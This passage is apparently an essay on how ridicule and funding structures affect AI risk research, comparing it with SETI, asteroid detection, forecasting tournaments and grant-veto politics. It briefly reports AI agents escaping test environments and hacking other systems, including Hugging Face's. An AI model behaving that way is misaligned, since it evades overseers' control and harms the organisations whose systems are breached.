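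Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a government cancelled a programme on AI risk because people had ridiculed it. In the terms used for the earlier cases, CAISI was renamed and partly restricted, and AISI was renamed and strengthened. However, the record is too short to be very comforting, as SETI also survived its first few years of mockery before losing its public funding. If we count five programmes on AI risk (the two institutes, the Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI, and an NSF programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems that began in 2023) and assume that ridicule ended none of them, the true rate of cancellation could still be as high as 45%.

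Some American academics probably also removed the word "safety" from their proposals in 2025, as NIH researchers had reworded theirs after 2003, but nobody has counted how many did.

### Comparison with SETI and asteroids

The reasons the historian Stephen Garber gives for the end of SETI can serve as a checklist for AI risk research. The asteroid programme had a similar giggle factor but did better on several of these points.

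| | SETI, 1993 | Asteroid programme, 2019 | AI risk research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $12.3 million | $157 million | Up to $10 million at CAISI; about £66 million at AISI |
| Constituency | Very small | A large laboratory, and earlier the planners of human spaceflight | Security officials, universities, advocacy groups, some companies |
| Discipline that claims it | None fully | Planetary astronomy | Computer science for testing; less clear for theory |
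| Early results | No signal | A growing catalogue of objects | Published faults in real models |
| Visible incidents | None | A comet's impact on Jupiter; Chelyabinsk | AI agents that broke out of test environments |
| Expert disagreement | Wide | Small | Wide |
| Science-fiction associations | Strong | Strong | Strong |

CAISI is smaller than SETI was. SETI's last budget was roughly $28 million in today's dollars, close to the President's request for CAISI. CAISI's ceiling is about what NSF was spending each year on political science when Senator Coburn attacked that spending. These comparisons suggest that CAISI is small enough for a determined legislator to eliminate without hurting many colleagues' districts.

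On the other hand, more people would notice a cut. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, the software company Workday and a trade association for software firms. SETI had no comparable group of supporters. Some of the signatories work mainly on catastrophic risk, but there is no mention of extinction or superintelligence in the letter. The signatories instead appeal to innovation, public trust and American competitiveness.

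Signing a letter is easy, and these signatories may not defend the programme if it becomes unpopular. Many of them want NIST's standards and measurements in general. If a senator proposed cutting only the work on hypothetical future systems, a software company would lose nothing it needs.

AI risk research probably differs most from SETI in its results. SETI never had a signal to show Congress, whereas CAISI can report a flaw that a company then fixed. Wide disagreement among experts is a weakness of both fields. Critics of SETI thought there might be nothing to find, while critics of AI risk research mostly accept that AI systems have faults but disagree about how serious these could become.

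### The warnings of 2026

Until recently, supporters of AI risk research had no event to point to like the collision of a comet with Jupiter. By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month.

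On 14 September, a group of House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess of several weeks until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). They said reasonable people could disagree about the details of regulation but not about the need to act. The Democrats were in the minority and could not set the timetable. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

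The proposals for a larger CAISI budget came too early to be a response to the warnings. The President made his request in April, House appropriators reported their figure in May, and the Science Committee voted in June. The Senate's November bill is the first spending proposal that Coxon's resignation could have influenced, and its summary gives no figure for CAISI.

The history of asteroid detection is a reason not to assume that attention will bring funding, since the 1994 impacts on Jupiter brought the search little money for well over a decade. Attention to AI may also lead to demands for regulation or better security at the companies, without more public money for research. After a frightening incident, a politician might tell the company responsible to pay.

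The incidents probably make it riskier to ridicule the research, because someone who jokes about runaway machines now has to consider how the joke will sound after the next escape. But this protection depends on what people remember, and it covers research on the faults in the news better than research on more remote problems.

### Testing, theory and AI welfare

Research that tests existing models is the least exposed to mockery. It produces results within months that security agencies and companies can use. Its terms, such as "evaluations" and "vulnerabilities", are also ones officials use about any software. A politician could still cut its funding on the grounds that it burdens industry or that companies should test their own products. Testers would have to answer these as arguments about who should pay and what the state should do.

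Theoretical research on alignment has fewer protections, because much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. AISI has supported one proposal in which two AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge which is telling the truth, even on questions too hard for the person to answer alone. Computer scientists analyse this idea with the mathematics they use to study how a weak verifier can check a powerful but untrustworthy prover. A public summary could make this research sound like paying robots to argue.

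Theoretical research is cheap and hard for critics to find, since most of its funding reaches universities as grants within larger budgets. But the Berscheid and Hutchinson cases show that a single grant can attract attention if its description is easy to mock, and a theorist would have no security agency to defend the work.

The easiest target would be research on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally important goals in the near future. It recommends that companies start assessing their systems for this, but does not claim that any current system is conscious. One serious objection is that scientists have no accepted test for consciousness, even in some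 animals, and a model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called the study of AI welfare premature and dangerous because it could encourage people to believe that AI systems are conscious when they are not.

An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar anyone from marrying one. The sponsor had practical concerns, such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm, but most people who heard of the bill probably remember the marriage ban. No government appears to run a programme on AI welfare, and most of the known funding is private, so politicians who mock the subject have little public money to cut so far.

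The greater danger may be to neighbouring research. If one grant to study chatbots' feelings appeared in the same budget as CAISI's security tests, a legislator could use it to ridicule both. Some planetary scientists had a similar worry when NASA moved SETI into their division. Officials who foresee such ridicule have a reason to keep AI welfare research out of public programmes altogether, whatever its merits.

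## Private money as protection

Researchers in easily mocked fields besides AI welfare might also want private money, to replace a cancelled grant or to avoid applying for public funds. SETI has the longest record of how well this works, having relied mostly on donors since Congress ended NASA's programme in 1993.

### What donors saved of SETI

Barney Oliver, a former Hewlett-Packard research chief who had worked on NASA's programme, asked rich acquaintances in Silicon Valley for help. Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth* reports that the SETI Institute raised $4.4 million within three months. Its largest donors were William Hewlett and David Packard, Paul Allen of Microsoft and Gordon Moore of Intel, who each gave about $1 million. The total reached $7.5 million, enough to run the targeted search of nearby stars until June 1995, according to Garber's chapter in Vakoch.

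The institute called the search Project Phoenix. NASA lent it equipment, and its engineers doubled the size of the system. They began observing in February 1995, only a month later than NASA had planned, according to SpaceDaily. By March 2004 they had spent more than 11,000 hours on about 800 stars, using large telescopes in Australia, West Virginia and Puerto Rico. The SETI Institute says that donors paid for the whole search and that it detected no signals.

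Donors did not save the whole-sky survey that NASA had been running from California. The institute expected to need $3 million a year for Phoenix, about a quarter of NASA's last budget for both searches. Phoenix also started with equipment that taxpayers had already paid for. A group that had to build everything itself would have needed far more than $7.5 million, and might not have been able to raise it.

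The rescue also had a political disadvantage, because researchers who successfully replace a lost grant make it easier to argue that they never needed it. SETI's supporters had told Congress that nobody else would pay for the work. Kevin Kelly, the former Senate staff member who thought the programme too narrow, later told Garber that Phoenix had proved them wrong. Garber replies that half of the programme had still disappeared.

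### A telescope without an operating budget

In 2001 Paul Allen gave $25 million towards the Allen Telescope Array, a planned set of 350 radio dishes in northern California. The institute raised another $25 million and had 42 of the dishes working by 2007. Running them cost about $1.5 million a year, plus $1 million for the research.

Donors had paid for much of the array's construction, but its operation depended partly on public money. The University of California, Berkeley ran it through a laboratory that received funds from NSF and the state. NSF cut its support by 90%, and California also made cuts. In April 2011 the institute put the array into "hibernation", with a small staff to keep the equipment safe, according to Physics Today's *funding runs out for telescope project designed to seek alien life* (2011).

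A public appeal then raised $200,000 from more than 2,000 people. *Jodie Foster Helps Revive SETI Search for Aliens* reports that one donor was Foster, who had played a SETI astronomer in the film *Contact*. The money would cover only about seven weeks of normal operating costs. The array restarted in December with help from an agreement with the US Air Force, so public money also contributed to its recovery.

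Larger gifts followed. The Space Review's *A funding breakthrough for SETI* describes Breakthrough Listen, a search that began in 2015 with a pledge of $100 million over ten years. In 1992, NASA had planned to spend the same amount over ten years, though the dollar was worth more then. In 2023 the institute received $200 million from the estate of Franklin Antonio, an engineer who had helped upgrade the array. The institute's searches for alien technology still received no government funding at the time, although much of its other research did, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Major Bequest Finally Puts the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence on Solid Financial Ground* (2023).

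According to *SETI Institute gets $200 million to seek out evidence of alien life*, the institute usually spends $25 million to $30 million a year on all its work, so the bequest is worth about seven or eight years of its budget. If the institute invested the money and spent 4% a year, it would have $8 million annually, less than a third of what NASA's programme cost in its last year, adjusted for inflation. Private money has kept the search going for three decades, but the institute had to wait until 2023 for a gift that made its future reasonably secure.

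### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety researchers are in a very different position, because their private funders already spend far more than the American government's institute. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which mostly means training and recruiting people.

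Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, but many of its figures are estimates, and they count different things:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Its own total for commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million expected | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
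| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million expected | Mostly other donors' money; the 2026 figure comes from hiring materials it has since removed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommended grants, most of them to reduce the risk of extinction from AI |
| All 13 funders | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion expected | The sum of Manifund's figures, which counts some money twice |

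Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at $409 million instead of $351 million because it adds up the public grant lists of two funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. By that count, Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total. The 2026 total is much less certain because it includes plans that may not happen.

Company programmes are even harder to add up because many offer services instead of cash. Nvidia has promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, has offered $5 million, partly as its experts' time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own product. None of these figures includes the salaries of the companies' own safety researchers.

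Congress allows CAISI up to $10 million a year, and Britain's AISI spends about £66 million. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is sixteen times CAISI's annual limit. Kempner's NIH researchers said that only federal grants could pay for studies as large as theirs. For many AI safety researchers in the United States, it is now closer to the truth that only private grants could pay for studies of that size. If Congress mocked CAISI and closed it, most of this private funding would probably continue.

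### Joint grants

A donor can also put money into a public programme. In 2023 NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz) started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It funded university research on guaranteeing that systems that learn from data behave safely, including in conditions their designers did not expect. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of making a system more accurate. It announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that autumn.

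This arrangement gave the donors NSF's peer review, which makes it harder to dismiss the research as a rich man's hobby, and let NSF pay for more research than its own contribution would have allowed. The programme also has a rather dull name, and nobody seems to have ridiculed the programme. A politician who did could not claim that taxpayers had paid for all of it.

But the researchers held NSF grants, so an official who cancelled them would probably have stopped the donors' share too. Joint funding therefore makes an attack less tempting but doesn't necessarily limit the damage. Separate grants, one from NSF and one directly from a donor, would protect a research team better against cancellation, though the team would have to write two applications and two sets of reports.

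Joint programmes can also combine several public agencies. AI Forge, a programme of DARPA and NSF that works with CAISI, offers American universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year of research on understanding and controlling AI. If one agency lost interest, the other could in principle carry on, though a hostile White House or Congress could still stop both.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By September it had committed more than $160 million to work on long-term risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

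In November, customers discovered that FTX could not return their deposits. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Researchers who were waiting for payments lost money they had planned to spend on salaries. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a small group that studies how to make advanced AI systems honest, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. The Center for AI Safety, which later organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, had received $6.5 million, and FTX's managers went to court to get records of what had happened to the money. Effective Ventures, a charity that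 supported several related projects, agreed to pay back about $27 million.

Losing a public grant is usually less disruptive than what the Future Fund's grantees faced. When NSF cancels an award, the university stops receiving money but does not normally have to return what it has properly spent. The Future Fund's grantees could have to return money they had already spent in good faith, for reasons unrelated to their work, its title or public ridicule.

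Other donors covered some of the losses. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups affected by FTX's collapse, but it also paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much the whole field could now afford. The collapse could therefore affect even researchers who had never applied to FTX.

Private funding can also shrink or fail to arrive for less dramatic reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in early-stage grants, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never arrived. By contrast, Congress has to pass a law to change an agency's budget, although officials can withhold some of the money.

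### Money from the companies under study

AI companies are an obvious source of funds for AI safety research, but taking their money is risky for anyone who may have to criticise them. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropists in setting up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one of the fund's aims was independent evaluation of the most advanced models. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first, which gave the companies less control over individual grants. But the institute closed in 2025, and the Forum, which the same four companies founded, took over. The fund has announced no new grants in 2026.

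Credits create a more subtle dependence. A team with $50,000 to spend on one company's product will naturally study problems that the product can help with. Mercor's grants exclude start-ups that sell AI training data, and therefore its competitors. A company is entitled to set such terms, but they are a reason for researchers not to treat corporate grants as a simple replacement for public ones.

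Nobody seems to have documented a company withdrawing a safety grant because the researcher criticised the company. The more likely danger is that researchers who hope for a second grant soften their conclusions or choose a less awkward question, much as the researchers Kempner studied dropped sensitive topics. Safety researchers may also need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, even if someone else pays their salaries.

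Independent donors can reduce the problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the chief scientist of Redwood Research helped investigate. Coefficient Giving had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so Redwood did not need OpenAI's money and was free to report what it found.

However, the donors' wealth increasingly depends on AI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated that AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is coming to depend on their market value. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the two listings to create the world's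 largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since gone public. It had pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Some funders have tried to limit their financial ties to the AI industry. Coefficient Giving says that by default it gives a malaria charity any shares it acquires by investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees propose. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules address direct conflicts of interest, but donors could still lose money if AI shares fell.

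### When the donor becomes the target

Private funding also gives critics something new to attack. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose its partners. They also thought that much AI safety research was self-referential and lacked proper criticism from outside experts. NIST said it had made no decisions and was considering a competition.

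These were ordinary, reasonable questions about public spending and scientific quality. Politico connected them to a donor by reporting that one likely partner was RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The gift had made RAND better qualified to do the work, but it also made RAND look less independent.

Critics have directed similar suspicions at individuals. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out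 how donations can do the most good and whose supporters had included Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. NIST appointed him anyway. In November 2024 Senator Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group with Open Philanthropy funding, should have registered as a foreign agent.

Critics of donor-funded staff are reasonably concerned about accountability. Nobody elected Moskovitz, but his money paid people who could help write laws on a subject he cares about. Even if he never told them what to do, he could fund a programme whose applicants tended to share his worries. An office with a free expert on catastrophic AI risk may spend more time on that subject than its voters would want. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, which could benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

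Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that they did not direct the fellows' work. Scientific societies have also paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because congressional offices often cannot afford technical experts. The fellows work for elected politicians, who can ignore their advice. Without them, an office might rely more on company lobbyists. These are good arguments for fellowships in general, but weaker ones for having one donor fund many of the fellows on a single subject.

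The concern also applies less strongly to research than to policy staff. Other scientists can repeat an experiment on whether a model hides its abilities, whoever paid for it, but outsiders can rarely tell how a fellow influenced a draft law. Publishing all grants and finding more donors would help with both. Coefficient Giving has made some progress in finding donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures.

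Donors can also drop researchers for fear of embarrassment. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". A private funder is free to do this and may have good reasons, but the recipient has no elected official to complain to and usually no right of appeal.

### Three funders and one scandal

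Suppose a research group gets 40% of its income from a government agency and 30% from each of two private donors. Each funder has a 10% chance of stopping its support next year. The group would lose more than half its income only if at least two funders stopped.

If the three decisions are independent, the chance that exactly two funders stop is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%. The chance that all three stop is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The group therefore has a 2.8% chance of losing at least half its income. But if the only danger is a scandal that would make all three withdraw together, the group has a 10% chance of losing all its income.

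| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent funders | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three funders with some shared risk | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Three funders that always stop together | 10% | 10% |

The third row assumes a 5% chance of a scandal that drives away all three funders, plus separate risks that bring each funder's total chance of leaving to 10%. Even this partial connection doubles the chance of losing at least half the income. That chance also depends on each funder's share. If the agency provided half the income and each donor a quarter, losing the agency alone would remove half, and the chance of losing at least half would be 10.9% even with independent funders.

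NSF launched its joint programme only three months after FTX collapsed, which suggests that the connection between public and private funders was weak. Private funders are more closely connected with one another. Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and part of the budget of Lightcone Commons, a newer fund. A group with grants from all three may therefore depend largely on one donor without realising it.

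A stock market crash could have the same effect as a scandal. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, are heavily exposed. One commenter guessed 10% or somewhat higher. Another suggested that donations might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A government grant would be useful insurance against a crash, because Congress could keep paying for the research even if AI shares had lost most of their value.

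## Where a programme sits in government

A government grant can protect an AI safety group from a fall in AI shares only if the government keeps paying, and payments are easier to stop in some parts of government than in others. A senator can strike out a NASA programme that has its own line in a bill, but would struggle even to find a project inside an intelligence agency. Five features of a programme's location affect how exposed it is to ridicule. Most arrangements that protect good research from ridicule also make it harder for voters and their representatives to stop bad research.

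| Feature | How it can limit ridicule | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts or officials approve each grant, not a politician | A joke has to persuade people who have read the proposal | Voters cannot remove the people who chose the project |
| No separate budget line | A floor amendment has nothing to strike out | Legislators cannot see what they are paying for |
| A law requires the work | Officials can point to the law, and only another law can remove the duty | The duty can outlast the reasons for it |
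| The host has a related mission | The host needs the results, so it has a reason to defend the work | The host may steer the research towards its own needs |
| Little duty to publish | Critics have fewer titles and summaries to quote | Outsiders cannot find waste or bad science either |

Two of these features protect less than they seem to. A project without its own budget line depends on the reputation of whatever else is funded from the same account, as the designers of the Policy Analysis Market found when their office got into trouble over data privacy. A legal duty does not guarantee funding, as the asteroid programme showed, so the bill to write CAISI into law would make the center harder to abolish but not much harder to underfund.

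### Forecasting under another name

In 2010, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, another part of the US government began funding research on the same problem. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American intelligence agencies, launched a programme whose stated goal, in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, was to improve intelligence forecasts by combining "the judgments of many intelligence analysts". The goal does not mention bets, but IARPA also asked for conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event if another happens, which the cancelled market's combined bets were supposed to provide.

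The research was a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study, five teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of people, who answered about 100 questions a year on social, economic and political events. The teams submitted daily forecasts, and an independent evaluator compared them with what happened. The benchmark was the plain average of another group's forecasts.

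The evaluator used the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

After two years the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was beating the benchmark by about 70%, compared with IARPA's target of 50%. The project gave more weight to people who had been accurate before, then pushed some of the combined forecasts towards certainty, for example from 70% to 90%. This push makes sense if each person holds different evidence, because each will then be less sure than someone who had all of it. Moving a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the expected score from 0.13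 to 0.09 if the true chance is 90%, but worsens it from 0.21 to 0.25 if the true chance is 70%, so the method works only when the group is too cautious.

A one-hour online class made individual forecasters about 10% more accurate. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts a good record on similar questions first among the things associated with accuracy, well ahead of subject expertise. Ordinary surveys also did better than prediction markets when their answers were combined using the new methods, which suggests the Pentagon could have pursued much of its original aim without a market.

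IARPA still funded prediction markets. One of the five teams, based at George Mason University, ran a market in which people could bet on combinations of events. Robin Hanson, who had helped design the cancelled market, worked on this one too. The team later ran SciCast, a similar market on science and technology. Traders used points instead of their own money.

### Why the tournaments survived

Secrecy explains little of this, because the tournament was public. The teams advertised for volunteers, and IARPA (2017) released millions of their forecasts. A senator who wanted an embarrassing example could have signed up and found one, since the questions covered violent confrontations between countries and how long foreign leaders would stay in power. A question about a coup in Jordan, the example that caused outrage in 2003, would have fitted among them. Secrecy does make IARPA's budget hard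 to attack, because the government publishes only a total for national intelligence spending, which was over $50 billion in 2010, not IARPA's share.

The change of design probably mattered more than the change of wording. IARPA's forecasters answered surveys or traded points, so nobody could accuse the agency of inviting people to profit from an assassination. Some forecasters were paid, but only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. The phrase "judgments of analysts" was certainly harder for a politician to ridicule than a sample screen about killing Yasser Arafat, but the first call for proposals for the Policy Analysis Market also had a dull title, and the programme was still cancelled.

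The move from DARPA, a defence agency, to IARPA, an intelligence agency, mattered mainly because IARPA worked for people whose job was to forecast. Odd research could go unnoticed at DARPA too, and Looney writes that the agency's low profile had mostly protected it from inaccurate scare stories until 2003. Hanson says that the earlier team had considered running its markets inside government agencies but opened them to the public instead, partly because moving money between agencies raised legal problems and partly because no single agency was strongly interested. Even at IARPA, potential users of the forecasts resisted at first, and analysts can be reluctant to give numbers that someone will later score.

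Politics had changed too. The intelligence agencies' mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction gave Congress a reason to want better forecasts. John Poindexter, whose reputation had hurt the first project, had left long before. Senator Wyden, who had led the attack on that project, sat on the committee overseeing the intelligence agencies during the tournament, and he does not seem to have objected.

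All of these changes happened between the two projects, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The best guess is that the tournament survived mainly because the most offensive feature was gone and the host wanted the answers. If so, researchers whose work would offend or amuse people under any design can take only limited comfort from the case.

### Australian ministers and the 27 vetoes

Australia is a better test of who approves individual grants, because ministers there had the final say for decades. The Australian Research Council (ARC) arranged peer review and recommended hundreds of projects a year, and the education minister normally approved them all. Three Liberal Party ministers rejected a total of 27 projects in the humanities and social sciences as a waste of money, according to Times Higher Education's *Labor minister vetos research grants on national security grounds*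 (2026).

| Minister | Grants announced or decided in | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Brendan Nelson | 2004 and 2005 | 3 and 7 |
| Simon Birmingham | 2017 | 11 |
| Stuart Robert | 2021 | 6 |

The practice may be older. According to Campus Morning Mail's *Over-ruling the ARC started way back*, Amanda Vanstone, education minister in 1996 and 1997, remembered vetoing grants as well. She defended the power, saying there was no point in sending projects to a minister who was expected only to rubber-stamp them. Her argument is reasonable because voters can remove a minister but not a panel of professors, though it is weaker when the minister does not tell voters about the decision.

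Press mockery probably contributed to Nelson's vetoes, which he could make without persuading anyone else. The newspaper columnist Andrew Bolt had been ridiculing the titles of ARC grants, and the journalist Gideon Haigh featured Bolt's columns prominently in a 2006 essay on the affair. After complaints about the first vetoes, Nelson brought people from outside universities into the process, including Paddy McGuinness, another columnist. McGuinness told the news site Crikey that a confidentiality agreement prevented him from commenting. Nobody has shown that Nelson took his list from a newspaper, and he was also acting during the "history wars", an ideological fight over how Australians should regard their past.

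Birmingham's case separates the private decision from the public ridicule more clearly. His vetoes were secret, even from the applicants, until the opposition senator Kim Carr asked about them at a hearing in October 2018 (Norton 2018). Birmingham then defended himself on Twitter, saying that most taxpayers would rather not spend $223,000 on a project called "Post orientalist arts of the Strait of Gibraltar". He relied on the title and did not criticise the method or the likely results. This is one of the few cases in which a decision-maker's own explanation depended on how the research sounded, though he may have had better reasons that he did not give.

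Robert's vetoes look more ideological. He said the six projects were poor value and did not serve the national interest, and researchers learned of the vetoes from the media on Christmas Eve, according to Research Professional News' *Pressure grows on education minister over “interference” in Australian Research Council awards*. One project was about school students who campaigned about the climate, and another was about politics in modern China. A duller title would probably not have helped the first, and critics told Crikey that understanding China was obviously in the national interest.

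Ministers vetoed 27 grants over the period and approved thousands. The vetoes may have done harm out of proportion to their number, because every applicant in the humanities knew that a minister could refuse a grant even after a successful review.

### After the Australian reform

In March 2024 the Australian Parliament moved the approval of most grants to a new board of the Australian Research Council. The education minister, Jason Clare of the Labor Party, said this would stop ministers using the council as "a political plaything". Ministers still approve the largest, nationally significant grants, and they can order the board to refuse a project on grounds of security, defence or international relations.

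No minister has vetoed a grant as a waste of money since then. This is weak evidence that the reform works, because Labor has been in power since 2022 and Liberal ministers made all 27 vetoes. The law's first proper test will come when a minister wants to reject a grant the board has approved and cannot call it a security risk.

Clare used the remaining power in May 2026, when he blocked 13 projects at once. A Liberal predecessor, Dan Tehan, had refused five on security grounds. The ARC would not give details of the 13, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger was real or whether any of the projects had an embarrassing title. A minister can decline to discuss a project he calls dangerous, but would have to defend calling one wasteful if someone found out. The change also makes art historians safer from refusal, though it may leave teams studying advanced AI with colleagues abroad more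 exposed than before.

### American appointees and the August 2025 order

The United States has been moving in the opposite direction. President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, mixes ridicule and ideology with substantive criticism. It opens with grants for drag shows in Ecuador and criticises "absurd ideologies", but it also raises the serious scientific problem that other researchers cannot reproduce many published results.

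Under the order, an appointee or designee must discuss a discretionary award with the review panel or programme office before approving it, and check that it advances the President's priorities where applicable. At least one expert in the field must review each scientific proposal. The order also asks agencies to support some researchers who may produce breakthroughs only in the longer term, and supporters of research on long-term AI risk could quote this provision.

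For a researcher with an odd-sounding project, the American order resembles the old Australian system, except that the veto belongs to many appointees and designees, few of them well known, rather than to one minister whom Parliament could question. They decide before the award, so a senator like Carr may have no approved grant to ask about. The argument for the order is the same as Vanstone's: voters elected the President, nobody is entitled to a grant, and reviewers can favour their own kind of work. Requiring appointees to publish a reason for each refusal would answer much of the objection, but the order does not do this.

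The order's legal position on 5 December 2026 has three parts, and news reports sometimes run them together.

- **The order** remains in force. Agencies can use it to review grants now.
- **The government-wide rule** that OMB proposed in May is on hold through 11 December. The pause, printed in the Congressional Record as Section 157 of the stopgap spending law, also covers any substantially similar rule, but not the order itself.
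- **The power to end existing grants** is narrower than the administration claimed. In July a federal judge decided that agencies may not cancel a grant because of priorities they adopted after awarding it, according to Feldesman's *Court Ruling Limits Agencies’ Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities* (2026). The government may appeal, and the case was not about appointees' review of new grants.

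The proposed rule would matter even though the order already exists, because a regulation has the force of law and would bind later officials until someone repealed it. *OMB Rule Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Financial Assistance Requirements* (Bradner, Crossan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule would let an agency end a grant that no longer served the "national interest" at the time of termination. That wording seems designed to allow the kind of cancellation the judge rejected under the present regulation, although the judge also relied on Congress's constitutional power over spending, which OMB cannot change. Agencies would not have to offer an appeal.

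One clause would require a university that passes part of a federal grant to another institution to ensure that the partner does nothing to cause "significant reputational harm" to the agency or the government. If harm occurred, the agency could order the university to end the partner's share. A study that is ridiculed nationally arguably harms its funder's reputation, whatever the quality of the science. The agency would have to show that the partner's own actions caused the harm, but a press release with an unfortunate title might be enough.

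Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that the rule attracted almost half a million responses. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 90 to 6 for the law that paused it. According to ACE's *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal*, the Education Department has proposed parts of the rule itself without waiting for the pause to end. *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the rule, cites reports that the White House also considered a committee of appointees who could veto NIH grants, though that plan may not be adopted.

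### Britain's agency for long shots

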